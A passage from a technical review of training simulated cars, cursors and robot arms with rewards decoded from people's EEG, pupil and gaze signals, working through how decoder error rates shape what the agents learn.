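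Occasional reliable feedback may help more. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier on every tenth training step, most training runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect verifier on every second step. The equivalent for a robot would be a task reward that doesn't depend on the decoder, or an occasional deliberate button press, though nobody in these studies tried either.

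Whether random errors only slow learning also depends on how much feedback is available. Egashira and colleagues scored 256 answers at each of up to 500 steps, for a total of up to 128,000. A person watching a robot make one move every two seconds would need 71 hours to provide that many responses.

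## A simulated car rewarded by its passenger's interest

Shih, Jangraw and colleagues (2017), in *Towards personalized human AI interaction*, faced the same shortage of human feedback when they trained a simulated car to slow down near things its passenger found interesting. Training took roughly 100 hours, which was too long for a person to wear electrodes throughout. Instead, they used brain and eye recordings of ten people from an earlier experiment to measure how often a decoder labelled objects correctly, then used those rates to generate rewards for the car.

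This was an early demonstration of an agent learning from decoded interest. As with a language-model verifier, false positives are rewarded, so the agent can earn reward for lingering near something dull. The error rates are in the reward formula, which makes the incentives of each of the ten agents easy to work out.

### Combining brain and eye signals

The recordings came from *Neurally and Ocularly Informed Graph-based Models for Searching 3D Environments* (Jangraw, Wang and colleagues, 2014). Participants rode through part of a virtual city, looked around freely and counted the objects in one category, such as grand pianos. These objects were the *targets*, and all others were *non-targets*.

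Each time a participant's eyes landed on an object, the decoder used three kinds of measurement:

- EEG from 100 to 1,000 milliseconds after the eyes landed, in nine slices of 100 milliseconds
- pupil width over three seconds, averaged in six half-second slices
- the time the participant spent looking at the object

Linear discriminant analysis turned each EEG slice, each pupil slice and the gaze time into a single score, giving each object 16 scores. A logistic regression then combined these into one interest score. The researchers fitted the two layers on different trials because an overfitted first layer performs better on its own training data than on new data, and a second layer fitted on the same trials would give its scores too much weight. The decoder labelled an object a target if its interest score was more than one standard deviation above the mean.

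In a later study from the same laboratory at Columbia University, *Integrating neural and ocular attention reorienting signals in virtual reality* (Lapborisuth, Koorathota and colleagues, 2021), the EEG was most useful 500–600 milliseconds after an object appeared. The pupil was most useful only after about 1.7 seconds, so it needs the longer window.

### Correcting and spreading the labels

The labels then went through a computer vision system called Transductive Annotation by Graph (TAG). TAG links the images of all the objects in the city, with stronger links between images that look more alike. It compares the coarse layout of the images and doesn't need to identify the objects in them.

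TAG first cleans up the decoder's labels. If the decoder labels nine pianos and a laptop, TAG drops the laptop as a likely false positive because it has only weak links to the rest, and adds the unlabelled object with the strongest links to the set, which is probably another piano. TAG then spreads the labels through the graph to objects the participant never saw. It scores each object by how strongly it is connected to the cleaned-up set, fits two bell curves to the scores, and places the cut-off where the curves cross.

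Jangraw and colleagues used noisy signals from a few glances to label objects throughout the city. They report that a median of 97% of the selected objects were real targets, compared with 25% for someone exploring the city without labels.

However, TAG can only help if the things a person likes also look alike, as grand pianos do. It would not help find shops that remind someone of their childhood. TAG also needs the decoder to be right fairly often. If most of the objects in the initial set are wrong, the real targets look different from the majority and TAG removes them.

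### The car and its reward

The car followed a lead vehicle that sped up and braked at random on a straight road. At each step the car could speed up, slow down or hold its speed. A run ended if it came within 5 metres of the lead vehicle or fell more than 60 metres behind. Alleys opened off both sides of the road, and 40% of them contained an object, with three non-targets for every target.

The agent received three successive frames of a small map showing the scene from above. From these frames, a neural network estimated the long-term value of each of the three actions, and the agent learned by *double deep Q-learning*. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent updates its estimates using the highest-valued next action, which is often the one it has most overestimated. The double version reduces this bias by using one set of estimates to choose the next action and another to value it. This helps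 when rewards are noisy, because noise makes overestimates more common.

The reward was the sum of two parts. The driving part was +1 while the car kept a safe distance and −10 when it didn't. The passenger's part was +3 near an object labelled interesting, −1 near any other object and 0 beside an empty alley. Shih and colleagues chose +3 and −1 to match the 1:3 ratio of targets to non-targets, so with perfect labels the passenger's rewards would average zero over all objects.

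Near a target, the label is right with probability TPR, so the passenger's part is on average

3 × TPR − 1 × (1 − TPR) = 4TPR − 1.

Near a non-target, the car receives +3 only when the label is wrong, which happens with probability FPR:

3 × FPR − 1 × (1 − FPR) = 4FPR − 1.

The two averages differ by 4J, as in the general formula. Their signs also matter, because the car can spend its time beside an empty alley for a reward of zero. Once FPR exceeds 0.25, a dull object earns the car more reward on average than an empty alley.

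With a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.1, the car earns +1.8 near a target and −0.6 near a non-target, so it does best to linger near targets and hurry past non-targets. With a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.3, it earns +1.0 and +0.2, so it gains by lingering near both. But it has to keep up with the lead vehicle and has only 55 metres of slack, so it would slow down most for targets, slow down a little for other objects, and make up the time beside empty alleys.

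The limit of 0.25 comes from the choice of rewards. If a target label adds *a* to the reward and a non-target label subtracts *b*, non-targets become attractive when the FPR exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b*). Rewards of +1 and −1 would have raised the limit to 0.5, so matching the rewards to the rarity of targets lowered the rate of false positives the car could withstand.

### What the ten agents learned

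All ten agents learned to brake when they got too close to the lead vehicle and to speed up when they fell behind. Runs grew to about 25 seconds on average. The driving reward didn't depend on the decoder, so an agent could learn to drive even with the worst decoder.

Targets stayed in view about 20% longer than non-targets. Objects were typically in view for one to two seconds, so the gain was a fraction of a second per object. Eight of the ten agents learned the preference. Shih and colleagues attribute the other two agents' failure to the low signal-to-noise ratio of the corresponding participants' data.

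The table shows the best and worst of the eight successes, the two failures, and a control with random labels. The rates are for the decoder and TAG together, and the last two columns follow from the formulas above.

| Participant | TPR | FPR | J | F1 | Reward near a target | Reward near a non-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (best) | 100% | 0.6% | 0.99 | 0.99 | +3.00 | −0.97 |
| 10 (weakest success) | 62.5% | 2.7% | 0.60 | 0.73 | +1.50 | −0.89 |
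| 2 (failed) | 98% | 95% | 0.03 | 0.43 | +2.93 | +2.80 |
| 8 (failed) | 100% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.40 | +3.00 | +2.96 |
| Random control | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.33 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

In both failures, the system labelled nearly every object as interesting. The car received almost the full +3 whichever object it was near, so the reward gave it little incentive to favour one over another.

The agent probably had enough data to detect the difference. By the statistical standard used earlier, that would take roughly 400 encounters with each kind of object for participant 2 and roughly 650 for participant 8, and a hundred hours of driving should include many more. But the differences were only 0.13 and 0.04 per reward, so the agent had very little to gain from changing speed when misjudging a distance carried a penalty of 10.

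The control is a useful check on the formulas. Its agent earned an average of +1 near any object and nothing beside an empty alley, so it should have spent longer near objects than near empty alleys. But Shih and colleagues found no significant difference in viewing time between targets, non-targets and empty alleys. The most likely explanation is that the effect was too small to detect. Across the ten participants, the average difference in reward between targets and non-targets was about 2.6, and it produced only a 20% difference in viewing time, so a difference of 1 might produce less than 10%. The formulas give the direction of the incentive, but not how much the car will change its driving in response.

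Shih and colleagues also plotted viewing time against F1 and concluded that better classification gives a larger difference between targets and non-targets. But the eight successful systems all had a balanced accuracy of about 80% or more, and the two failures were at 50–52%. None were in between, where most single-trial brain decoders fall, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the preference fades as a decoder gets worse.

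### How a weak signal became a blanket label

A low signal-to-noise ratio doesn't fully explain the two failures. A decoder that can't tell targets from non-targets should label objects at random, and this one could label an object as interesting only if its score was more than one standard deviation above the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of them are that high, and under any distribution it can't be more than half. The decoder alone therefore couldn't have labelled 95% of the non-targets as interesting. Something in the later steps must have spread the label to more objects.

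The choice of cut-off is a likely cause. Besides the crossing bell curves, the paper describes using the classification threshold with the highest F1 for each participant. This rule works poorly when the scores carry no information. With one target for every three non-targets, labelling a random half of the objects as interesting gives an F1 of 0.33, while labelling all of them as interesting gives 0.40. Maximising F1 therefore favours a threshold that labels everything as interesting when the decoder is useless. Participant 8's F1 was 0.40, the same score a program would get by labelling every object as interesting without using the recordings.

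Maximising J instead wouldn't create this pressure, since J is zero for both kinds of useless labelling. A designer could also reject any cut-off with an FPR above 0.25, or leave out the passenger's reward if J is close to zero, so the car would drive normally for passengers whose signals it can't read.

Choosing a threshold by F1 also requires knowing which objects are targets. The experimenters knew this because they had told participants what to count. A car that has to learn what its passenger likes would not have this information, so the rates might be worse than those in the table.

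### Mistakes that change and mistakes that stay

Whenever the car was near an object, the simulation drew a random number, compared it with that participant's TPR or FPR, and gave a reward of +3 or −1 accordingly. The rewards were not based on which specific objects the system had misclassified, so the same piano could earn +3 on one run and −1 on the next. In a real system, TAG would give the piano one label, and the car would get the same reward for it every time.

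Suppose a city has 100 pianos and 300 other objects, the passenger likes pianos, and the system has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.1. It labels 70 pianos and 30 other objects as interesting.

If the labelling mistakes are random each time, the average reward is +1.8 for every piano and −0.6 for every other object. After enough training, the car slows down for all 100 pianos and nothing else, so its behaviour is more accurate than the labels it learned from.

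With fixed labels, 30 of the pianos earn −1 every time and 30 of the other objects earn +3 every time. A car that can recognise individual objects will learn to slow down for the remaining 70 pianos and those 30 other objects. However long it trains, 30% of the objects it slows down for don't interest the passenger, and it drives past 30% of the pianos without slowing down.

The map also made the task easier by showing each object as a dot whose brightness indicated its true category, even when the reward was wrong. The agent only had to learn which of two brightness levels brought higher rewards, rather than work out from the rewards what targets looked like, and it could average the rewards over all objects of the same brightness.

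Either shortcut alone would have protected the car, because labelling mistakes do lasting damage only when they stay the same and the car can recognise the objects they affect. If each object had kept the same label but the map still showed true categories, the car couldn't have told the 30 mislabelled pianos from the others and would have treated all pianos alike. If the car had seen each object in detail but the mistakes had been redrawn each time, they would have averaged out for each object.

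In practice, a designer would probably draw the map using the system's own labels, because the true ones are unknown, and learning would then look perfect. A car using participant 2's labels would quickly learn to slow down for every bright dot and collect +3 each time. Its training curves would not show that 95% of the dull objects were bright dots too, so an experimenter would have to learn this by asking the passenger.

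None of the ten participants rode in the trained car, so the 20% measures how long targets were within visual range, not whether anyone looked at them or enjoyed the ride. The targets were "interesting" only in that they belonged to a category participants had been told to count, which is at best a proxy for preference.

Shih and colleagues expected that decoding a passenger's interest live would improve the system. Once the car had learned to adjust its speed, the passenger would pay more attention to the targets and the decoder would become more accurate. But live decoding could also make the system worse. If the car slows down by mistake near a dull object, the passenger has longer to stare at it. The decoder may classify the longer gaze as interest and reward the car for slowing down, so the car does it again.

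### How well the decoder works without TAG

Columbia offers the method for licensing. Columbia Technology Ventures' *Brain-deep AI interface for user-responsive reinforcement learning* lists aircraft and smart homes among the method's possible uses, but the validation it mentions used the simulated car. The laboratory's later work focused on the decoder.

Lapborisuth and colleagues tested the same combination of EEG, pupil width and gaze time in a virtual reality headset, without TAG. Eighteen participants travelled down a street at constant speed and counted pictures of one category on billboards. The decoder's AUC was 0.79 when they kept their heads still and 0.77 when they turned to look. The combination performed better than any one signal alone. The EEG and pupil scores were most closely related to how long a participant looked at the picture.

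If the scores for targets and non-targets follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.79 means that the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy would correctly label about 72% of targets and mislabel about 28% of non-targets. Under the car's reward scheme, targets would then earn +1.9 on average and non-targets +0.1, so the car would be slightly attracted to dull objects. A stricter cut-off that mislabels only 10% of non-targets would lower their average reward to −0.6, but it would also detect only about 44% of targets and lower their average reward to +0.8. TAG is therefore responsible for much of the accuracy behind the eight successes.

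Decoding someone's EEG live while they drive is harder still. In *Closed-loop EEG study on visual recognition during driving* (Aydarkhanov, Ušćumlić and colleagues, 2021), twelve people drove a simulator at up to 80 kilometres an hour while looking for one of four symbols on roadside boards. The software combined the EEG responses to the boards along each stretch of road to guess which symbol the driver was looking for. It was right 37% of the time, against 25% by chance. In a later analysis of the same data, the AUC for telling a target from a non-target was at most 0.6.

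By the same conversion, an AUC of 0.6 means a TPR of about 57% and an FPR of about 43%, so the car would earn +1.3 near targets and +0.7 near everything else. TAG would help little here because Aydarkhanov and colleagues chose symbols that looked alike so that drivers had to look straight at each board. Participants also had to steer, and a new board appeared about every 0.9 seconds, both of which made the test harder than a passenger's ride would be.

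### Predicting the brain response from the road scene

*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) also avoided keeping a person in the loop, but it used the brain signal as a warning. Twenty people drove in virtual reality behind a car that braked without notice. The car's braking produced a P300 that was larger when participants had to brake themselves than when software braked for them. The researchers used eye tracking to discard trials in which the driver wasn't looking at the car ahead.

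They then trained a small neural network to predict from images of the road whether the driver's response would be strong or weak. The network was right 82% of the time on data with equal numbers of strong and weak responses, which corresponds to a J of about 0.64. During training, the agent lost up to 1 point at each step, in proportion to the predicted probability of a strong response. It also lost 100 points for a collision and 1 for standing still, and gained a reward for keeping a good following distance.

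In the emergency braking task, the agent's driving score was 79 out of 100, compared with 16 for the same learning algorithm without the brain-based penalty. An agent trained on people's choices between pairs of video clips, which took about ten hours of manual work, scored 66. The difference between 79 and 66 could easily be due to chance, because each result comes from only five training runs and the spreads were 31 points for the brain-based agent and 39 for the one trained on choices. In a left-turn task, the brain-based agent scored 57 and the basic one 45, which is also weak evidence with so few runs.

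Zhuang and colleagues describe their work as the first EEG-based reward modelling for autonomous driving. The claim is fair if a reward model has to predict the brain's response to a scene, but Shih and colleagues had used EEG to reward a simulated car nine years earlier.

The network's mistakes persist because it gives the same output whenever it sees the same images. The driving agent sees the same type of images, so it can learn to seek out dangerous scenes that the network wrongly rates as calm. The collision penalty limits the damage because it doesn't depend on the network.

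It is also unclear how much the brain data contributed. Strong responses mostly occurred when the car ahead braked, and a penalty for such scenes would probably make an agent more careful even without EEG data. The comparisons did not include a network trained on shuffled EEG labels or a simple penalty whenever the car ahead brakes, either of which would have tested this.

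## Reaching tasks taught by error potentials at low accuracy

The simulated-car experiment included no system with a balanced accuracy between 52% and 80%. Researchers have tested this middle range live on a simpler task, in which a person watches a cursor or robot move step by step towards a target. Decoders that classified only 60–75% of moves correctly were accurate enough to train the cursor or robot, but these tasks had few positions and few possible targets.

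### Small and large errors

*Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals* (Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez, 2010) reports the graded-reward experiment mentioned earlier. As Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe it, two volunteers watched a simulated arm reach for one of five positions. The middle position was correct, the ones beside it were small errors and the outer two were large errors. The decoder distinguished left errors from right ones about 90% of the time for one volunteer and over 80% for the other. For large versus small errors, the figures were about 70% and 60%.

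Each volunteer then chose a target, and the arm had to find it from the decoded rewards. It settled on the right one in about 92% of runs for the first volunteer, after roughly 70 moves, and in about 75% for the second, after roughly 100. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time, but 70 moves is a lot for choosing between five targets.

The decoder became less accurate when the target changed. The first volunteer had picked the position just right of the middle, and the second had picked the far left. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues suspect that this explains the drop in accuracy. During calibration, a reach to the far left had always been a large error. If the decoder had partly learned to respond to the direction of the movement, it would have penalised the reaches the second volunteer wanted.

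The size of an error was hard to decode with a real robot. In *Single Trial Recognition of Error-Related Potentials During Observation of Robot Operation* (2010), Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez recorded four people watching a robot arm make 500 reaches. Their decoder recognised 79% of errors and 83% of correct reaches, for a J of 0.62. When distinguishing small errors from large ones, its rates were 58% and 60%, for a J of 0.18. By the earlier formula for comparing two actions, an agent would need more than 90 trials per action to learn from the size of an error, but about 5 to learn from whether an error occurred.

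### A cursor and two robot arms

Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, therefore had a good reason to use a plain reward of +1 or −1. Twelve able-bodied volunteers each took part in three experiments on separate days:

- A cursor moved left or right along a row of nine squares, with the target at one end.
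- A simulated robot arm moved up, down, left or right among 13 positions.
- A real arm did the same task two metres from the volunteer, pointing at positions 15 centimetres apart on a transparent panel.

To calibrate the decoder, each volunteer watched about 350 moves, of which 20% were wrong. The decoder then taught the device for a practice run, and if it did worse than chance, the researchers retrained it and tried again. Calibration took 25 minutes on average and 45 at most. This procedure removed useless decoders before the test, so the experiment can't show how a device behaves with one.

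In the test, only the volunteer knew the target. The device started with random moves and used Q-learning to update its estimates after each move. A run lasted 100 moves, or about four to six minutes. Whenever the device reached the target, the software moved it at least two positions away.

| | Cursor | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder accuracy during the test | 73.8% | 72.5% | 74.3% |
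| Targets reached per run | 12.4 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| Targets reached by random moves | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Final path length (shortest path = 1) | 1.19 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Targets per run, new targets | – | 14.4 | 12.5 |
| Final path length, new targets | – | 1.81 | 1.47 |

The accuracies combine correct and wrong moves. The article shows separate hit rates for the two only in a plot of individual volunteers. If the two rates were similar, J was between 0.45 and 0.49. Every result was above the chance threshold of 54–56% except one, from a volunteer watching the simulated arm.

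The decoder's accuracy stayed about the same throughout a run, even though the device moved at random at first and made fewer mistakes later. Calibrating the decoder on rare errors therefore did no obvious harm.

The researchers also checked whether the decoder was detecting eye movements instead of judgements. They used it to guess the direction of moves that the volunteer had judged in the same way, and it was right 49–52% of the time, no better than chance. The "new" targets in the table are a second check. During the decoder's calibration, the arms aimed only for the top and bottom positions, yet they later learned to reach the left and right ones about as well.

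### Why 100 moves were enough

The cursor had very little to learn. The target was at one end of the row and the square at the other end allowed only one move, so only seven squares offered a choice between two moves. The 100 moves therefore gave about seven judgements for each of the 14 combinations of square and move. A decoder with this accuracy needs about 11 judgements for each, by the formula for comparing two actions. Seven is too few to be confident about every square but enough to get most of them right.

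The cursor's final path length was 1.19 times the shortest, which is probably as good as this design allowed. The device made a random move at least 20% of the time to keep exploring, and about half of the cursor's random moves would have gone the wrong way, so even a cursor that had learned every square perfectly would need about 1.25 times the shortest path. The arms' paths stayed at 1.5 to 2 times the shortest. The decoder was no worse for the arms than for the cursor, so the likely reason is that the arms had more combinations of position and move to learn, up to 52, with about two judgements for each.

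The person also judged every move as it happened, which made learning easier. The device didn't have to work out which of its last 20 moves had led to success, so the researchers could use a discount factor of only 0.4, which makes a reward three moves later count for about 6% of its value.

Such heavy discounting also protects against pacing back and forth. With the cautious detector described earlier and a discount factor of 0.99, pacing brought more reward than finishing. At 0.4, the total discounted reward is about 1.3 for going straight to a target five moves away and about 0.9 for pacing. Runs in this experiment also always lasted 100 moves, so the device couldn't collect more reward by prolonging them.

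Iturrate and colleagues conclude that a device can learn from any decoder that is statistically better than chance. This is true if the device has unlimited time and the decoder's mistakes are random. It isn't a useful guide for a run of 100 moves, because a decoder with equal hit rates of 56%, the cursor's chance threshold, would need about 212 judgements per action.

The number of targets reached also varied widely, with standard deviations of five to eight per run. The article doesn't report how much of this variation came from differences in decoder accuracy, but an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers measured the relationship.

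### Pooling evidence about the target

In *Shared-control brain-computer interface for a two dimensional reaching task* (2013), Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez used a different method. A cursor moved around a grid of 25 squares, any of which could be the target. Before the test, the software computed the best route to every square, so the brain signal was needed only to identify which square the person wanted.

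The software started by giving all 25 squares the same probability. After each move, it multiplied the probability of each square by

*p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*),

and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. Here *p* is the decoder's probability that the person judged the move correct, and *q* is how strongly the best route to that square favours the move.

Suppose the cursor moves right, which has a *q* of 0.9 for square A and 0.1 for square B. If *p* is 0.75, the factor is 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, so the odds shift towards A by 7 to 3. If three such readings favour A and one favours B, the odds are still 5.4 to 1 for A, because the mistaken reading cancels only one of the correct ones. The software stopped when one square reached 90%.

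Four people tested the system, first with five fixed targets each and then with five of their own choosing. The cursor found all 40 targets. It took 25 moves on average for the fixed targets and 21 for the chosen ones, while a random walk would take about 150. The results for the fixed targets show the effect of the decoder:

| Participant | Correct moves recognised | Wrong moves recognised | J | Moves to find the target |
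|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 79% | 0.62 | 16 |
| 4 | 71% | 77% | 0.48 | 17 |
| 3 | 82% | 63% | 0.46 | 23 |
| 2 | 61% | 78% | 0.39 | 43 |

Runs with higher accuracy tended to have a shorter time to the target (correlation −0.47 for fixed targets and −0.79 for chosen ones). Part of this is luck, because each run had only a few dozen judgements, and a run in which the decoder happens to do well is both more accurate and shorter.

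Information theory gives a rough idea of why so few moves were enough. Picking one square out of 25 takes log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits of information. A yes/no judgement that is right 75% of the time carries at most 0.19 bits, so complete certainty would take about 25 judgements, and the 90% certainty used here about 20. The actual averages of 25 and 21 moves are close to this. (The comparison is loose, because the decoder gave a graded probability instead of a yes or no, and not every move separates the remaining squares evenly.)

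The saving came from using each judgement to update the probabilities of all 25 targets, so the cursor could find the right one without visiting most of the grid. In ordinary Q-learning, a judgement of "move right from this square" mainly informs the agent about that move on that square.

A similar advantage appears in two offline cursor studies by Chavarriaga and colleagues, which Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues also review. The learner kept probabilities for moving left or right given the target's location. It learned the correct rule in about 40 trials with three positions and only about 50 with twenty, presumably because it didn't have to learn each position separately.

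A short list of targets can even replace calibration. In another study in the review, Iturrate and colleagues started with no trained decoder. The software worked out which moves would have been right for each of the 25 possible targets, then favoured the targets whose pattern of right and wrong moves best matched the recorded EEG. With eight people, the cursor reached its first correct target after 165 steps on average, compared with 306 in simulations of the usual calibration. It reached more correct targets (6.9 against 4.0) but also more wrong ones (1.5 against 0.1). Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues think the decoder's poor accuracy early on may explain the wrong ones.

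### Two targets at 60% accuracy

Schiatti and colleagues (2018) tested a robot with even weaker decoders. According to Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, the robot moved on a grid of 25 positions with two possible targets. It first learned a route to each target and then had to find out which one the person wanted. The reward was +1 if the decoder found no error and 0 if it found one.

The robot received information about the target's position as well as the brain signal. If a decoder with 60% accuracy is equally reliable on correct and wrong moves, a correct move receives an average reward of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, so the brain signal alone could have rewarded the robot for wandering.

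Schiatti and colleagues first simulated decoders that were right 100%, 80% and 60% of the time. In route learning, the error feedback cut the first attempt from 80 steps to 20, and learning with even the 60% decoder was more efficient than Q-learning without feedback. In the second stage, the robot took 3–5 steps to reach the current target with a perfect decoder, 7 with the 80% decoder and 15 with the 60% decoder. The robot identified the right target on more than 70% of steps.

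These numbers are plausible for a choice between two targets. If each of 15 judgements is right 60% of the time, a majority vote picks the right target 79% of the time. This assumes that every move goes towards one target and away from the other, which isn't true of all moves on a grid.

The increase from 7 to 15 steps understates the effect of the decoder's mistakes, because both counts include the 3–5 steps that the walk takes even with perfect feedback. The steps added by mistakes rose from about 2–4 to 10–12 as J fell from 0.6 to 0.2.

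Eight people then took part in live tests, four with visual feedback only and four with touch as well. Decoding accuracy was about 60% in both groups. The robots corrected their routes after 5–8 rounds of learning with touch and 8–11 without, though overall learning didn't differ significantly between the groups. While the robots were learning the target, 60–80% of their steps were correct, which Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues consider consistent with the simulation at 60%. The result is modest, since a robot that picked one of the two targets at random would head for the right one half the time, but it does show some learning from a signal that was wrong on about two moves in five.

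### What happens with more positions

If the grid grows from 5 × 5 to 25 × 25 squares, a learner that treats every square separately has about 2,500 combinations of position and move to learn instead of 100. With a decoder that is right 75% of the time, it needs about 10 judgements for each combination, or 25,000 in total. At one move every 3.25 seconds, the average for the 2015 robot arms, the person would have to watch for almost 23 hours.

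Pooling scales much better to more targets. Identifying one of 625 targets takes 9.3 bits, twice as many as identifying one of 25, so about 50 judgements could be enough. Moving the cursor might then take longer than identifying the target.

However, pooling only works if the software has a complete list of targets and a way to reach each one, and most robot tasks don't come with such a list. Iturrate and colleagues acknowledge that simple Q-learning scales badly and say it is an open question whether their approach extends to more complex tasks. They suggest transferring knowledge from earlier tasks or starting from human demonstrations.

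The few attempts at harder tasks have had limited success. *Shared Control of a Robot Using EEG-Based Feedback Signals* (Iturrate, 2013) applied pooling to a real mobile robot that moved continuously, and describes the results as preliminary. According to the review by Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, the experiment had only one participant, and the robot reached its goal in both runs, after 60 and 121 seconds. The review also covers a study by Luo and colleagues, who used error signals to train a model that predicted rewards for four standard simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper. Twelve people took part, three for each robot. Errors were detected with 70% accuracy, close to that of the 2015 experiment, and the agents performed worse than those trained on deliberate human answers. Luo and colleagues say that more trials improved the results, but Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues found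 it unclear how the comparison was made.

Another option is to get more information from each brain response. Wirth's *Towards A Semi Autonomous Brain Computer Interface* sorted the responses to a virtual robot's moves into four classes instead of two. These classes distinguished types of error and separated reaching the target from only getting closer to it. The system used them to update the probability of each possible target.

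Recent work still concentrates on feasibility. A 2025 thesis by Fidencio, who was also first author on the 2022 review, combines error potentials with reinforcement learning and includes feasibility studies of a new experimental task. Fidencio's practical reason for wanting systems that adapt is that many people never reach high decoding accuracy and may need extensive calibration every day. Kim's 2025 robot-arm experiment used replayed EEG, so it doesn't replicate these live tests.

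Pooling can also push the probability of the wrong target towards 100%, because the formula treats each judgement as new evidence even when the decoder repeatedly misreads the same kind of move. The same can happen without any decoding mistakes. If a person wants the robot to take a longer route around something fragile, they will object when it takes the shortest one. The software assumes that people want the shortest route, so it will count each objection as evidence against the right target.

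## Gesture learning on a robot with accurate error detection

In the reaching experiments, the decoder usually misjudged a quarter or more of the moves. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, trained a robot arm with decoders that averaged about 90%, again with the error potential as the only feedback. The person also did more than watch. They made hand gestures, and the arm had to learn which movement each gesture called for. (Su Kyoung Kim works at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The Kim of the 2025 robot-arm study belongs to a separate group in South Korea.)

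### The task and the calibration

Participants moved a hand to the left or right to send the arm that way, and made a fist to send it forward. A Leap Motion sensor, which tracks hands with infrared cameras, turned each gesture into four numbers, three for the direction the palm faced and one for how far the hand was closed. The arm then made one of three preprogrammed movements, each lasting up to two seconds.

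Seven people worked with a simulated arm for 90 actions each, following instructions on a screen. Seven worked with the real arm for 60 actions each and chose their gestures freely, so the researchers used video to determine which actions had been right. Two people took part in both experiments.

For calibration, participants watched 360 movements, 40 of them wrong, while a screen showed what the arm was supposed to do. They made no gestures, so calibration with the simulated arm took 24 minutes, about half the time it would have taken with gestures. The decoder therefore learned from observation ErrPs but then had to detect interaction ErrPs.

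The decoder classified each movement twice, using one window that started 0.1 seconds before the movement and another that started with it. The arm received a reward of 1 if the decoder detected no error in either window, and 0 otherwise. This rule catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. If each window had a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, and the two were independent, the rule would have a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 19%, raising J from 0.70 to 0.77. The gain is probably smaller, because the windows overlap for 0.6 of their 0.7 seconds.

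### How the arm learns gestures and actions together

The learning algorithm is a *contextual bandit*, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each episode consists of one action. The agent sees a context (here the four numbers *x* from the sensor), acts, and receives a reward for that action. A wrong reward can't spread to earlier states because each episode has only one state.

The algorithm, LinUCB, keeps a matrix *A* and a vector *b* for every action. *A* starts as the identity matrix and *b* as zeros. For a new gesture, each action gets the score

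θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x), where θ = A⁻¹b.

The first term is the predicted reward. The second is a bonus for actions the arm has rarely tried with similar gestures, and α sets its size. The arm takes the action with the highest score, receives the reward *r* and updates that action's records:

A ← A + xxᵀ and b ← b + r·x.

Suppose the sensor records a left gesture as (−1, 0, 0, 0) and a right gesture as (1, 0, 0, 0). If the arm moves left after a left gesture and receives a reward of 1, the first entry of *A* becomes 2 and that of *b* becomes −1, so the first entry of θ becomes −0.5. The predicted reward for moving left is now +0.5 after a left gesture and −0.5 after a right one. No separate program classifies the gestures, so the arm starts learning both to recognise them and to respond to them from this single trial.

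Before each session, Kim and colleagues pre-trained the algorithm on three examples of every gesture, recorded from another person, with perfect feedback. They also tested one participant without this pre-training, and learning was stable, with a balanced accuracy of 85%.

### How often the arm was wrong

Balanced accuracy averaged 91% with the simulated arm and 90% with the real one. (The article's discussion gives 92% for the real arm, probably by mistake, since 91.9% was the share of the arm's actions that were correct.) The simulated arm averaged 9.6 errors in 90 actions and the real arm 4.9 in 60. Random choices would have produced about 60 and 40 errors. The simulated arm made significantly fewer errors in the second half of the session than in the first.

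The table gives the results for each person. The numbers of detected errors follow from the published rates.

| Participant | Arm's errors | Errors detected | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated 1 | 6 | 6 | 2% | 99% |
| Simulated 2 | 7 | 6 | 4% | 91% |
| Simulated 3 | 13 | 12 | 17% | 88% |
| Simulated 4 | 19 | 17 | 21% | 84% |
| Simulated 5 | 6 | 6 | 27% | 86% |
| Simulated 6 | 5 | 5 | 2% | 99% |
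| Simulated 7 | 11 | 11 | 23% | 89% |
| Real 1 | 5 | 5 | 4% | 98% |
| Real 2 | 6 | 3 | 4% | 73% |
| Real 3 | 4 | 4 | 11% | 95% |
| Real 4 | 7 | 4 | 11% | 73% |
| Real 5 | 4 | 4 | 11% | 95% |
| Real 6 | 4 | 4 | 4% | 98% |
| Real 7 | 4 | 4 | 5% | 98% |

Better detection generally went with fewer errors. With the real arm, the correlation between TPR and the number of errors was −0.90. This correlation depends on participants 2 and 4, whose decoders missed about half of the arm's errors, and the arm made only two or three more errors with them than with the best participant. The TPRs are also very uncertain, since a TPR of 100% measured on four errors is compatible with a true rate as low as 40%.

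In the simulated sessions, a more accurate decoder did not always mean fewer errors by the arm. Participant 5's decoder flagged 27% of correct actions as errors, about 23 in all, yet the arm made only six errors, as few as with participant 1's nearly perfect decoder. Participant 7's decoder caught every error, but the arm still made 11 errors, which Kim and colleagues attribute to poor recording of that person's gestures. The two worst results came from participants 3 and 4, whose decoders produced many false alarms and also missed some errors.

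It is unclear how much the brain signal contributed to the real arm's success. Participant 2's arm received a reward for half of its mistakes and was still right 90% of the time, which suggests that much of its accuracy came from pre-training. A test of a pre-trained arm with random feedback would have settled this, but the article doesn't report one.

### When the arm misreads the gesture

Participant 7's result points to a second source of wrong rewards. *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020) separates the decoder's mistakes from the gesture sensor's. The sensor misread about 6% of gestures, sometimes because the hand was out of range and sometimes because people changed a gesture without noticing, for example by closing the hand at the end of a "right" gesture so that it resembled a fist.

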